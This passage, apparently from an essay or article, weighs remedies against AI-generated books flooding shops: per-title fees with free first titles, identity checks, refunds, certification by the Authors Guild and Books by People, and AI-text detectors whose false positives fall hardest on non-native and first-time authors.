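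The shop could avoid this by charging only for volume, for example by making each person's first three titles free and charging 50 for each later one. Most newcomers would then pay nothing, and the author with 456 titles would owe 22,650. The shop would have to verify identities so that nobody could start again under another name, but this need not be expensive, as Rasenberger puts the Guild's cost at around $2 a person. Identity checks would still exclude some people without suitable documents, and a seller could borrow a friend's name.

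Refunds are even easier for a newcomer to offer, since they require no reputation or upfront money. Certification can also help newcomers. The Guild accepts unpublished manuscripts, and the four founding partners of Books by People are small independent presses, which have more to gain from an outside guarantee than Hachette does.

Defenders of these remedies can also reply that doing nothing harms newcomers. If readers come to expect slop from unknown names, a free upload is worth little to an honest beginner. That argument is stronger for fees and refunds than for detectors, which can single out individuals. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the technology company Wipro, told Birchall that detectors often flag her work. She is not a native English speaker and writes in short, structured sentences. Pangram's makers report fewer such errors in recent versions, with an overall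 false-positive rate of 0.04%. But a first-time author who is wrongly flagged has no earlier books to show that she has always written that way.
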